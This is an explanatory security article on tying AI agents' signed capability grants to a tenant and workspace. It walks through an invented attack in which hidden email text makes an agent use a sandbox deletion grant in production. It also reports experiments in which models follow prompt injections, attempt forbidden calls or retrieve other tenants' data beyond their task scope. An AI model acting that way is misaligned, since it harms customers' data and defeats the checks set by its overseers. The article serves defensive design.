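# Binding AI agents' capability grants to a tenant and workspace

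## What are capability grants, tenants and workspaces?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that read a mailbox, change a database or send a payment. The model produces only text, and other software carries out any tool calls in that text. A capability grant (a grant, for short) is a record, usually a signed token, that permits a stated tool action under stated conditions. Suresh and Gao (2026) explain in *AgentCap* that agents commonly run with credentials that stay valid for a whole session, so an attacker who hides an instruction in a web page or an email can redirect an agent that already has permission, without having to defeat a permission check. A system that uses grants instead decides separately whether to allow each call.

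### From proposal to execution

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to tidy its customer database, and the model emits the call `delete_customers(inactive_since="2024-01-01")`. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, a server advertises each tool with a name and a schema for its arguments, and the model fills in the values. At this point the call is only a request. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a design in which the model never receives credentials for the database or the payment service and "only emits proposals".

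The proposal goes to the issuer, the component that evaluates policy and signs the grant. AgentCap's issuer signs only if seven conditions all hold, including that the tool is in the catalogue, that a trusted source supports the sensitive arguments, and that the agent already holds any permissions the new one depends on. A grant can be very narrow. In AgentCap's sample banking policy, a grant to send money covers one call, expires after 30 seconds, and is unavailable if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read.

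The grant then travels with the call to the executor, the component that holds the real credentials and carries out the tool action. (AgentCap splits this job between a gateway that verifies the grant and a tool server behind it.) This may take milliseconds in a small system, but in a larger one the call may wait in a job queue until a worker process is free or a manager has approved it. That worker may run on a different machine from the issuer. It takes no part in the policy decision and has only the grant, the call and its own configuration to work from.

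In Chen's protocol, the executor redeems a grant only if several values still match those recorded at approval, including the policy version and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the information the decision was based on. Without this check, if the database changed between approval and execution, an approval given for its earlier state could authorise a change to the new one.

An attacker who controls what the model reads can influence parts of this path and not others:

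| Component | What a manipulated model can influence | What should be out of its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The tool, the arguments and any stated purpose | The list of available tools |
| Issuer | The facts that the policy takes from the request | The policy itself and the signing key |
| Grant | When and where the agent presents it, if the agent carries it | Its contents |
| Job queue | Which calls enter it | Which worker takes the job, unless routing depends on the arguments |
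| Executor | The arguments it receives | Its credentials and configuration |

The right-hand column describes a design goal that rests on assumptions. Suresh and Gao assume that the attacker cannot forge signatures or reach a tool by another route. Chen offers no defence if an injected instruction mints tokens directly or if someone takes over the executor. AgentCap requires a stated purpose for a call and checks it against a list of permitted purposes, but the model supplies the purpose, so it deserves little trust.

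The executor's check is still needed when the model has been told the rule. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a gate with two layers. The first is a signed token in the system prompt, with an instruction that high-risk calls require it. The second is a separate check in the software that runs the tools. In an earlier test with a spoofed record in the model's context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden call in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in all of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The external check rejected every unauthorised call. This result follows from how the check is built, as the paper acknowledges, and would hold however a newer model behaved.

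### Tenants, workspaces and the boundary between them

Services that run agents often serve many customers from the same machines and database. A tenant is one customer or organisation whose data and policies the service keeps separate from those of others. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), whose examples come from hotel software, states the basic requirement that a request made for one tenant must not read another tenant's data.

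A workspace is a division within a tenant, with its own resources and policy. The usual workspaces are a sandbox, where developers experiment on copied or invented data, and production, where the customer's real business runs. The line between two tenants, or between two workspaces, is a deployment boundary if an approval given on one side should not apply on the other.

The retailer's call to `delete_customers` doesn't specify whether to act on the sandbox or production. The executor looks up the database's address and password in its own configuration. Given the same code and arguments, a sandbox worker finds a test copy, while a production worker finds the live database. Likewise, the same call can affect different tenants' data when a worker selects the database, or the rows in a shared table, using settings that aren't in the call.

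Good security practice can make calls even less specific. Baig and colleagues recommend removing the tenant identifier from the tool's arguments, so that a hotel agent calls `get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)` and the server derives the permitted hotels from a verified credential. This prevents the model from naming another customer's hotel. But the text of the call can then be identical for every customer, so an approval that records only the tool and its arguments would match any customer's call.

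The policies may differ too. The retailer might let its sandbox approve deletions automatically, since the worst outcome is reloading a test copy, but require a manager's consent in production. A sandbox approval is therefore a judgement about deleting test data, and the executor can tell that from the grant only if the issuer identified the workspace in what it signed. AgentCap's token has thirteen fields, including the agent, the action, the resource and the session, but none for tenant or workspace. A deployment could include either in the resource name, but the sample banking policy does not, since its resource is `bank_account/transfers`.

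### Signed tokens and who may present them

AgentCap encodes its grants as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a format that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, specified in 2015. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015) calls each piece of information in the token a claim, which pairs a name with a value. A grant's claims might include the issuer (`iss`), a unique identifier (`jti`), an expiry time (`exp`) and the permitted action.

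In AgentCap, the issuer signs the claims with a private key and attaches the signature. The executor checks the signature with the matching public key and doesn't need to contact the issuer. The check fails if anyone changes even one character of the claims after signing. Anyone who holds the token can read the claims unless the issuer also encrypts the token. The format permits unsigned tokens, so the executor must require a signature.

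Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten grant stays useful. The standard requires the recipient to reject a token from its expiry time onward, but allows some leeway for differences between clocks, usually no more than a few minutes. That leeway hardly matters for a login session, but two minutes of it would make a 30-second payment grant usable for five times as long.

A valid signature proves that someone with the issuer's key signed exactly these claims. It does not prove that the policy behind the decision was sound, that the facts have stayed the same, that the grant is unused, or that the executor reading the token is in the workspace the issuer intended. Jones and colleagues warn that nobody can rely on a token's contents for a trust decision unless those contents are secured and "bound to the context necessary for the trust decision". Their example is about whether the named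 issuer controls the signing key, but the wording is broad enough to cover tenants and workspaces.

The JWT standard requires software to ignore any claim it does not understand, unless the application sets a stricter rule. An issuer can therefore add a `workspace` claim and sign it correctly, but the claim has no effect if the executor was not written to check it.

A bearer token works for anyone who has it, so if a grant issued as one leaks into a log file, anyone who reads the log can use it. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* addresses this for OAuth, a widely used framework for letting one program act on a person's behalf. The issuer ties the token to a public key. Each time the client uses the token, it must prove that it holds the matching private key, which someone who has copied only the token cannot do.

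Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig specified how a JWT declares the key that its presenter holds. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not a standard), requires agents' tokens to declare such a key. Each time the agent presents its token, it signs a small additional token with its private key, and the component guarding the tool verifies both tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) instead suggests that the service send a random string for the agent's software to sign. Its design also keeps the private keys in a separate module, outside the text that the language model processes, so that an injected instruction cannot make the model print them.

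Proof of possession shows who is presenting a grant. An agent that works in both the sandbox and production may hold the same key in each, in which case its proof is valid in both.

### The confused deputy

The idea behind grants is older than AI agents. In the 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler was kept in a directory called SYSX and had permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's command, and no way to indicate which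 one it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a particular file and authorises writing to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have written its debugging output using only a reference the user could supply.

A language model that reads untrusted text is a deputy of this kind, because it acts with its user's authority while processing emails and documents that strangers wrote. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model has no internal division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. He therefore calls it "inherently confusable". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage, preferably with deterministic safeguards outside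 it. Baig and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and add that testing can't solve the problem, since passing any number of trials bounds the failure rate but doesn't rule out failure.

An executor that serves several workspaces is also a deputy, and it resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than the model does. It is ordinary, predictable code, so hidden text in an email will not confuse it. But it may hold credentials for both the sandbox and production, and the executor cannot determine from a grant that names only `delete_customers` and a date which one the issuer meant. Hardy wanted a capability to identify the object of an action as well as authorise the action, and this grant only does the second.

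### Three senses of replay

"Replay" has a harmless meaning in this literature. Chen records an agent's proposals once and reruns them through policies with different budgets to see which actions each policy would have released. For a fair comparison, the same proposals, starting state and contract must produce byte-identical output, a property Chen calls replay determinism. An auditor could use the same property to re-evaluate an old decision. Such re-evaluation does not reuse anyone's permission, so it is not the kind of threat that grants must withstand.

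In security, replay usually means presenting a token a second time. If a grant permits one refund, presenting it twice could produce two refunds. The common defence is to give each grant a unique identifier and have the executor refuse any identifier it has seen before. The JWT standard provides the `jti` claim for this purpose. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, single-use tokens stopped all 452 immediate attempts at reuse. However, the test ran in a single process, and multiple executors would need to share the record of used identifiers to get the same result.

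Replay can also mean presenting a grant somewhere it was not issued for. A record of used identifiers does not prevent this. If the retailer's agent obtains a grant in the sandbox and presents it for the first time to the production executor, the identifier is unused, the signature is valid and the 30 seconds may not have run out.

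## How can a sandbox grant authorise a production action?

Context smuggling means presenting a grant issued in a permissive context to an executor in a stricter one. The attacker doesn't have to forge a signature or change an argument. The company, records and times in the following example are invented.

### An invented attack on Acme

Acme is a tenant of a service that hosts customer databases. Its sandbox workspace holds 200 synthetic contacts, and its production workspace holds 18,400 real ones. Acme's staff use the same agent in both. A tool named `crm.delete_inactive` deletes every contact with no activity since a given date. The sandbox policy permits calls to this tool automatically, while the production policy requires a person to approve each one.

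An attacker emails Acme's support address. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to get permission for a clean-up in the sandbox and then submit the job to the production queue. At 10:00 the agent asks the sandbox for permission to call `crm.delete_inactive(inactive_since="2024-01-01")`. The issuer applies the sandbox policy and signs a grant with these claims (a real token would give the times as numbers):

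```
{
  "iss": "crm-issuer",
  "jti": "g-7f31",
  "exp": "10:10:00",
  "action": "crm.delete_inactive",
  "args_sha256": "5c1e...a9"
}
```

The last claim is the argument digest, a hash of the arguments after the issuer has put them in one standard form. Extra spaces or a different field order don't change the digest, but a different date does.

The issuer has made no mistake so far, because in the sandbox the job would delete 31 synthetic contacts that nobody needs. But the agent attaches the grant to a job in the production queue, and a production worker takes that job at 10:02.

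| Check | What the production executor compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The grant with the issuer's public key | Pass: both workspaces trust this key |
| Expiry | 10:10 with the current time, 10:02 | Pass: eight minutes remain |
| Action | The action in the grant with the one in the job | Pass: both are `crm.delete_inactive` |
| Argument digest | The digest in the grant with a fresh hash of the job's arguments | Pass: the date is the same |

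The executor then connects to the database named in its own configuration, the live one, and deletes 6,100 real contacts. Nobody at Acme approved the deletion, because the production policy runs only when someone requests a production grant, and the agent never did. The executor's log will contain a correctly signed grant for exactly the call that ran.

### Why the check gives the same answer in both workspaces

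Let a be the call, g the grant, and V(g, a) the executor's check, which returns either accept or reject. A correct check would accept g in the sandbox, where policy allows a, and reject it in production, where policy forbids a. But g and a are identical in both places, so V returns the same result in both. Accepting lets the attack succeed, and rejecting also blocks sandbox jobs that the policy allows.

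Better cryptography doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker uses the original arguments. A longer hash would only make it harder to find different arguments with the same digest.

The executor must also check where the issuer approved the call, either from a signed claim or by looking up the grant's identifier in the issuer's records. Suppose a manager at Acme does approve the same deletion in production. That grant would differ from the smuggled one only in its identifier, its expiry time and the signature over them, so an executor configured only with its own location, "production", would have no basis for accepting one and rejecting the other.

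Careful argument binding can make calls from different tenants or environments look more alike. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) is a vendor's description of its own authorisation system, which binds each permit to a hash of the action in a standard form. The design requires proposals with the same effect to produce the same hash, so that an agent cannot evade a rule by rephrasing a call. In one example, three differently worded requests to send an email reduce to the same four fields: tool, recipient, subject and body. These fields include neither a tenant nor an environment, so two customers sending the same message would get the same hash.

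Faramesh's permits also record the policy version, and its executor rejected all 50,000 attempts to use a permit under an outdated version. The same check would stop the smuggled grant if Acme's sandbox and production policies had different version labels, but not if both were labelled `v12` or if a single policy file contained the rules for both workspaces. In the multi-tenant version of the design, Fatmi also scopes permits to a tenant, but this does not separate workspaces within that tenant. The published bypass tests include replaying a permit with a changed action, but not with the same action in another workspace.

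### What the attacker needs

A sandbox grant can authorise a production action only if the production executor trusts whoever signed the grant. At Acme, one issuer signs grants for both workspaces with the same key. *Vouchsafe* (2026), which describes tokens that can be checked offline, makes the general point that replaying a token elsewhere confers no authority unless the verifier there trusts the token's issuer for the requested scope. If Acme's production executor had trusted only a key reserved for production grants, the sandbox grant would have failed the signature check.

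The attacker also needs a way to put a job in the production queue. Acme's agent has legitimate work in both workspaces, so it can already submit jobs to either queue, and the hidden text only has to influence which queue it chooses. In another system, the attacker might use an internal interface that accepts any job with a grant attached and relies on the executor to check the grant properly.

Similar assumptions have caused problems with older tokens. *Chai* (2026) reports a replay weakness in a widely deployed identity service that used SAML, an older standard for signing in to several services with one account. The signature on a SAML response proves that the response is authentic, but not that it hasn't been used before, and the specification doesn't make any one layer of software responsible for detecting reuse. Some libraries record used messages, but many leave this to the application,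 and the developers of each layer can easily assume that the layer below does it. The workspace check can be missed in the same way if the developers of the issuer, the queue and the executor each assume that another component performs it.

Finally, the arguments must refer to data that exists in production. A cut-off date does, since every contact database has contacts older than it. A record number identifies one contact, but if Acme created its sandbox by copying production data and replacing the names, contact 4812 may exist in both. Even random identifiers will match if the copy preserved them. The attack fails at this step only if the identifier exists nowhere outside the sandbox.

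Even then, the attacker gains something only if the sandbox policy is more permissive about the call than the production policy.

### Names that include the workspace

Acme could make the call itself more specific by adding a fully qualified resource name, which gives the full location of the thing to be changed:

`crm.delete_inactive(resource="acme/sandbox/contacts", inactive_since="2024-01-01")`

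The argument digest now covers the workspace. If the attacker changes `sandbox` to `production`, the digest no longer matches and the executor refuses the job. If the attacker leaves the name unchanged, a production executor that uses it will either reach the synthetic contacts or find no such resource, so the real records survive in both cases. One of Fatmi's examples similarly reduces several requests to deploy a payments service to a standard form that includes `environment: production`, so a permit for a test environment would have a different hash.

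This protection works only if the executor uses the name to select the database. If the production worker always connects to the database in its configuration and uses `resource` only for logging, the digest will still match, and the worker will delete real contacts under a grant that names the sandbox.

The sandbox issuer also has to check the resource name before signing. The agent could ask it to approve a deletion in `acme/production/contacts`. If the sandbox policy allows `crm.delete_inactive` without checking the resource, the issuer will sign, and the digest will then protect the wrong name from alteration.

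Checking that the caller has access to the named resource doesn't solve this, because Acme's agent has access to both workspaces. A credential can also cover several tenants, so a request for the wrong tenant may still pass validation. In trials by Baig and colleagues, a service that correctly validated a tenant parameter still served all 26 out-of-scope requests that agents made.

### Another tenant, or an honest mistake

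The Acme attack crosses between two workspaces of the same tenant. An attack between tenants follows the same steps, but the grant may be easier to get. Suppose the hosting service offers free trials, and the attacker opens an account as Borealis. As that tenant's administrator, the attacker can write a policy that permits every deletion and then obtain a valid grant for `crm.delete_inactive` without deceiving Borealis's agent or anyone who works there. If one issuer key serves all customers, the remaining difficulty is getting a job into Acme's queue.

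Keeping each tenant's policies separate doesn't prevent this. Fatmi requires that no decision for one tenant depend on another tenant's policies. The issuer in this example obeys that rule, since it consults only Borealis's policy for Borealis's request. The rule fails later, when Acme's executor treats the result as a decision about Acme.

Sometimes one user legitimately works for several tenants, such as an employee of a company that manages a group of hotels. Baig and colleagues' main security goal is that a caller should receive data only from tenants it has permission to use. This goal doesn't restrict which of those tenants the agent may act for during a session, which they address separately by checking the user's role. An action approved for one hotel but carried out at another in the same group would therefore meet the goal, even if the second hotel had a stricter policy.

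The same failure can happen without an attacker. An engineer at Acme might copy a sandbox service's settings into production and forget to change the policy address, so that production jobs arrive with sandbox grants. Or a retry program might put a failed sandbox job in a default queue that production workers read. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) notes that agent systems commonly retry failed steps, run tools in parallel and pass work between agents. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an authorisation will be used once and in a single context.

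*How Tool Calling Auth Changes When You Move from Single-Tenant to Multi-Tenant*, by the authentication software vendor Scalekit, uses a hypothetical scenario to show how such a mistake can go unnoticed. A company builds an agent that updates one customer's sales records through Salesforce. When a second customer joins, its credentials go into the same store. An hourly background job that carries no customer identifier takes the first Salesforce token it finds and changes the first customer's records. Salesforce accepts the update because the token is valid, and the problem is discovered six weeks later. The job picks the wrong credential, whereas Acme's executor accepts the wrong grant, but in both cases the software can't connect the permission to the customer it was meant for.

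Human approval of a sandbox action can also accidentally authorise a production one. In Fatmi's design, requests with the same hash wait for the same decision, and in one test a single approval released 500 waiting requests. If a deployment left the workspace out of the hash and kept one record of pending approvals for both workspaces, a person who approved Acme's sandbox deletion would also release an identical deletion waiting in production.

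### Theft, altered arguments and double execution

In an incident report, context smuggling can look like several other attacks that need different defences. One is token theft, in which someone uses a token that belongs to someone else. The *Resilient Risk based Adaptive Authentication and Authorization (RAD-AA) Framework* (2022) describes access token injection, in which an attacker puts a leaked token into a legitimate client to impersonate a user. Its remedy is to bind the token to the client. This would not help Acme, because the agent that presented the grant is the one the issuer gave it to.

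An attacker can get approval for a call and then change its arguments before running it, for example by moving the cut-off date from 2024 to 2026 so that the call deletes more contacts. The argument digest detects this change.

Double execution means carrying out an approved action more often than the approval allows. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with permission to transfer $500 once. The transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. An issuer that tracks only which tokens have been used may sign a new one, and the agent pays twice. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay and propose keeping a lasting record of how many times each user approval has led to an action. Acme's deletion ran only once, so a limit of one execution per approval would not have stopped it.

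CapLease might stop the smuggled grant for a different reason. It identifies an action by the user, operation, arguments and target resource, and separately records which executor may carry it out. It has no field for a tenant or workspace. A fully qualified resource name could identify the tenant or workspace, and the executor field would distinguish sandbox from production if their executors had different identities.

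### Authority laundering

An agent can also misuse authority within a single workspace. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) defines authority laundering as a failure in which a value that should serve only as evidence gains the power to select, authorise or trigger a privileged action. One of its examples is a log from an automated software build. An agent can reasonably use the log to find out which file failed, but text in the log should not lead it to choose a tool called `prod_admin.run_sql` or mark a change as approved. The resulting call may be well formed, so checking its format won't reveal the problem.

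The paper's system, CXI, tracks which sources influenced each field of a proposed call. Text an attacker could have written can influence a protected field only after trusted code has checked a specific value and released it for that field. A file path taken from the log can then fill the `file_path` argument, but that release doesn't let it fill `approval_state`. CXI combines the evidence for the fields, the exact effect of the call and the permission to run it into one record, the action manifest. Its gate executes the call only if all three authorise the same action.

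In 400 trials with coding agents, CXI's gate let through no unauthorised field, effect or call, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks. Of the other 169 trials, 73 produced output the system could not parse, 61 had no authorisation for the proposed effect, and 35 ran an authorised action that did not complete the task. The security result depends on CXI recording every influence correctly and on every tool call passing through the gate.

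Laundering corrupts the decision to act, whereas context smuggling can misuse a sound decision outside the context in which the issuer made it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes laundering in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where a user's signed mandate authorises a purchase. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but the purchase may still not reflect what the user wanted if someone manipulated the agent beforehand.

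Acme's attacker used both techniques. The email influenced the choice of queue, which is laundering, and the executor then accepted a sandbox grant in production. CXI could block the first step if its policy treated the queue as a protected field. It could also block the second step for code changes, which it was built to handle. Its manifest includes the repository and workspace, so the same change submitted in another workspace produces a manifest that doesn't match. Only this second protection would help with the honest routing errors, because no untrusted text influenced those calls.

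### The name is not standard

No established source uses the name "context smuggling" for this attack. Similar names refer to other things. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) uses "tool-call smuggling" for an attack on how software parses calls. Cloud Security Alliance's *Control the Chain, Secure the System* discusses "agent session smuggling", in which a research agent inherits access to a financial assistant's `buy_stock` tool and makes a trade because of an instruction hidden in a news summary.

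The closest published work uses several terms. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* refers to "replay and context-binding failures" in payment mandates. *TRAP* (2026) uses "misbinding" for cases in which an agent applies an old approval to a different object. In its file-sharing tests, the model did not discard the approval when the environment changed without notice, and discarded it only some of the time when explicitly told it had been revoked. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies "residual-authority replay", in which a user's approval stays usable after the circumstances that justified it have changed.

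"Context binding" also has more than one meaning. Baig and colleagues use it to mean taking a caller's permitted tenants only from a verified token. Applied to Acme, that rule would confirm that the agent may work for Acme but would not require the grant and the executor to belong to the same workspace.

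## Has authority crossed tenants or contexts in real systems and experiments?

The attack on Acme is invented, but real services have let authority from one customer or system take effect in another. The two best-documented cases happened at Microsoft and did not involve AI agents. A third, at the software company Asana, affected a server built for AI applications.

### Microsoft Entra: the token named its tenant

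Microsoft's Entra ID manages sign-in and permissions for organisations that use Microsoft's cloud, and each organisation has its own tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema discovered that a token from his test tenant let him act as a user or an administrator in a different tenant. His *One Token to rule them all* (2025) explains the flaw, which Microsoft registered as CVE-2025-55241.

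The flaw involved two tokens, one inside the other. A Microsoft service uses an "Actor token" to call another service on a user's behalf. Entra signs this token, and its issuer and audience claims both contain the identifier of the tenant it came from. The calling service then puts the Actor token inside an unsigned outer token, which names the user to impersonate and the tenant to access. In this case, both tokens went to the Azure AD Graph API, an older interface for managing an organisation's users and settings.

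Mollema changed the tenant identifier in the outer token and expected the API to deny access. Instead, he got an error that the user did not exist in the other tenant, which meant the API had accepted the token and looked for the user there. When he supplied the internal number of a user who did exist in that tenant, the API returned the tenant's data.

Unlike Acme's smuggled grant, the Actor token identified the tenant where the issuer had approved it, and its signature was valid. But the API failed to compare that tenant with the one in the request, so the tenant claim alone was not enough to prevent the attack.

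An attacker impersonating an administrator could have created accounts, changed permissions and then accessed the organisation's email and files. Customers could not have protected themselves with stricter settings, because Actor tokens bypass Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules. Each token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft released a worldwide fix three days later.

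Microsoft told Mollema that its internal telemetry showed no abuse, but that is weak reassurance because Entra did not log the Actor tokens it issued and the API did not log reads. Changes usually left an audit entry, but anyone who didn't know what to look for would think a legitimate administrator had made them. Mollema tested the steps only in tenants he had permission to use, so his work proves that the flaw existed but not that anyone exploited it. He thought an attack from the public cloud would probably have failed against Microsoft's separate national clouds, because they sign tokens with their own keys.

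### Storm-0558: a consumer key opened enterprise mail

Attackers did exploit a related failure two years earlier. In May and June 2023, a group known as Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which several sources link to the Chinese state, downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

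Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key let the group forge tokens that should have worked only for consumer email. Microsoft ran a separate identity system for enterprise customers, with its own signing keys.

The separation failed where applications verified the tokens. Customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's active signing keys, so Microsoft published one list for its consumer and enterprise systems. But it did not adequately update the software kits that it and its partners used to verify tokens, and the kits did not distinguish consumer keys from enterprise ones. As a result, the enterprise mail service accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The service should also have checked whether that key had authority over enterprise accounts.

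Storm-0558 forged its tokens, while Acme's attacker used a grant that the real issuer had signed, so this was not context smuggling in the strict sense. The verification mistake is similar, though, because in both cases the software accepts a valid signature without checking whether the authority behind it extends to where it is used. Microsoft already had separate keys, but they protected enterprise accounts only if the verifier checked which accounts each key covered.

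Age limits on keys did not help either. Microsoft had planned to retire this key in March 2021 but delayed. It rotated consumer keys by hand, and stopped rotating them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

The State Department detected the intrusion with an alert it had written for a detailed mail-access log, available only with a premium licence. It contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen credentials or compromised a device, and took ten days to discover that the tokens carried a consumer signature.

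The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. Neither the Board nor Microsoft, which had investigated 46 hypotheses, could establish how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft speculated that the group learned by trial and error that consumer keys worked on enterprise accounts. Mollema found the Entra flaw similarly, by changing one field and seeing what happened.

### Asana: data exposed through an MCP server

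On 1 May 2025, as Lyons reported in The Register, the project management software company Asana released an MCP server that let customers query their Asana data from AI applications. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. Asana told customers, in a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025), that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other MCP users. The information could include projects, teams and tasks. No outside attacker caused the incident.

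Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. Its status updates, collected in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described this to users as maintenance. As part of the fix, Asana reset every connection to the server, and customers had to reconnect manually, according to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025).

The extent of the exposure is uncertain. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* describes a month of leaks, apparently counting from launch to discovery, whereas Asana's notice mentions only possible exposure. Lyons notes that Asana's incident report did not explain the coding error. The missing check might have been in token handling, a database query or a shared cache, and each would need a different fix. The incident shows that a server for AI applications can fail to keep tenants apart, but it isn't evidence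 that an agent chose the wrong tenant or that anyone reused an approval.

| Incident | Source of the authority | Where it took effect | Missing check | Was an AI agent involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra, 2025 | A token from one tenant | Other tenants, in the researcher's tests | The tenant in the signed token against the tenant in the request | No |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Tokens forged with a stolen consumer key | Enterprise mailboxes | The signing key against the type of account | No |
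| Asana, 2025 | An MCP user's connection | Possibly other organisations' data | Not disclosed | The server was for AI applications, but nothing suggests a model caused the error |

### When the agent can choose the tenant

Baig and colleagues tested what happens when the choice of tenant depends on a model. Their agents used hotel software for a user who had permission to see three hotels but was currently working on one. A tool server held the only database credentials. The researchers counted a trial as a leak if the server's log showed that any result contained data from a hotel other than the current one, regardless of what the agent told the user.

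The experiment included 373 trials with eight model configurations and three versions of the server. In the first version, the agent named a hotel in a parameter, and the server checked that the user had permission to see it. The second version removed the parameter and took the hotel from the session. The third restored the parameter and added a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. In the most informative trials, the agent was given a plausible business reason for wanting figures from a second hotel.

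| Version of the server | Trials with a plausible request | Other-hotel data returned through the tool |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hotel parameter, with a permission check | 41 | 26 |
| No hotel parameter | 56 | 0 |
| Hotel parameter, permission check and standing instruction | 33 | 0 |

In the first version, agents tried to read the other hotel's data in 26 of the 41 trials, and the server allowed it every time. The permission check worked correctly, since the user had access to all three hotels, but it could not determine which hotel the task was about.

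The overall leak rate of 63% averages over large differences between models, so a different mix of models would have changed it. Claude Opus 5 requested the other hotel's data in all 18 of its trials, while three versions of GPT-5.6 declined in all 15 of theirs. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the request in all three trials each, as did two small open-weight models in one trial each. The server returned the data for all 26 requests, regardless of the model, which is the more useful result for someone designing the interface.

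These reads may not all have been wrong. A manager responsible for three hotels might have a good reason to compare them, and Baig and colleagues deliberately chose a request that could be legitimate. Several agents raised a concern about authorisation but supplied the figures anyway. The experiment shows that only the model's decision limited the task to one hotel, not that agents made 26 clear mistakes.

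Other trials used overt prompt injections, either in the user's message or in a record that the tool returned. With the hotel parameter present, 46 of 132 such trials leaked data. Claude resisted the injections in all 26 of its trials and GPT-5.6 in all 30, but GPT-5.4-mini complied in 18 of 36 and Gemini in 27 of 36. Although Claude resisted these obvious attacks, it followed the plausible request every time in the first version, so testing it only against injections would have overstated how well it kept the hotels apart.

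The standing instruction seems to have worked well for Claude, which leaked in all 18 trials without it and in none of the 18 with it. The other 15 trials of the instruction used GPT-5.6, which had already declined the plausible request without it, so there was no improvement to measure. The researchers did not try the instruction on Gemini or GPT-5.4-mini, the models most susceptible to injection. None of the 33 trials with the instruction produced a leak, but the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate still extends to 10%.

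Removing the hotel parameter prevents a valid call from naming another hotel. Agents made a detectable attempt to reach another hotel in 24 of the 56 trials, and none of those calls passed through the tool. There may have been more attempts, since calls over MCP had no hotel field to record them. But in 12 of the 56 trials, the agent got around an unsigned record of its permitted scope and obtained another hotel's data.

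### Tests of the production server

The hotel company's production server takes each user's permitted hotels from a signed token. Baig and colleagues sent the server seven kinds of invalid request, including one whose token had added hotels but the old signature, one whose token had a corrupted signature, and one whose token was marked as unsigned. The server refused all seven.

The researchers did not test whether the server would accept a valid token, so a server that rejected every request would have passed these seven tests. A separate test makes that explanation less likely. They ran one real user's permissions through the production code that reads claims and builds database queries, and checked every table the tools could use. No query returned data from outside the user's permitted hotels, and a different set of permissions returned only the data it allowed. This test did not pass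 a signed token through the complete server, so neither it nor the seven earlier tests cover the whole path.

The seven requests also don't test for context smuggling, which means sending a genuine, unaltered token to a place where it should not work.

Data in the hotel database could also cross between tenants through a common type of query that finds a reservation and then looks up the guest in a second table. If the software restricts only the reservations to the current hotel, it may still retrieve a guest record created by another one. Baig and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the links between tables crossed a tenant boundary at least once. For the worst link, 15.72% of rows did, because the hotels shared a guest registry. They measured this from totals and did not run a query that would expose guests' details. An executor could therefore match a grant to the right tenant and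 still return another tenant's data, unless it applied the tenant restriction to every table in the query.

Some of the authors work for the company that operates this system, and the study covers only one database. The agents only read data. An agent asked to delete reservations at another hotel might have been less likely to proceed, or the company might have added a confirmation step. The production log is also of limited use for investigations, because if a user has access to several hotels, a query for the wrong one looks the same as a correct query.

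### Approvals that outlive their context

Coding agents provide evidence about a different boundary, between the context in which a user approves an action and a later one in which the agent reuses the approval. These agents run commands on a developer's computer and often ask permission first. Many offer to remember the answer to avoid asking repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues cite security advisories for two such products. In Google's Gemini CLI, a saved permission stayed in force across workspaces and contributed to a flaw that let attackers run code. In OpenAI's Codex, a permission from earlier work could remain valid after the agent entered a repository that an attacker controlled. Here a workspace means a project folder, which does not necessarily correspond to a sandbox or production environment.

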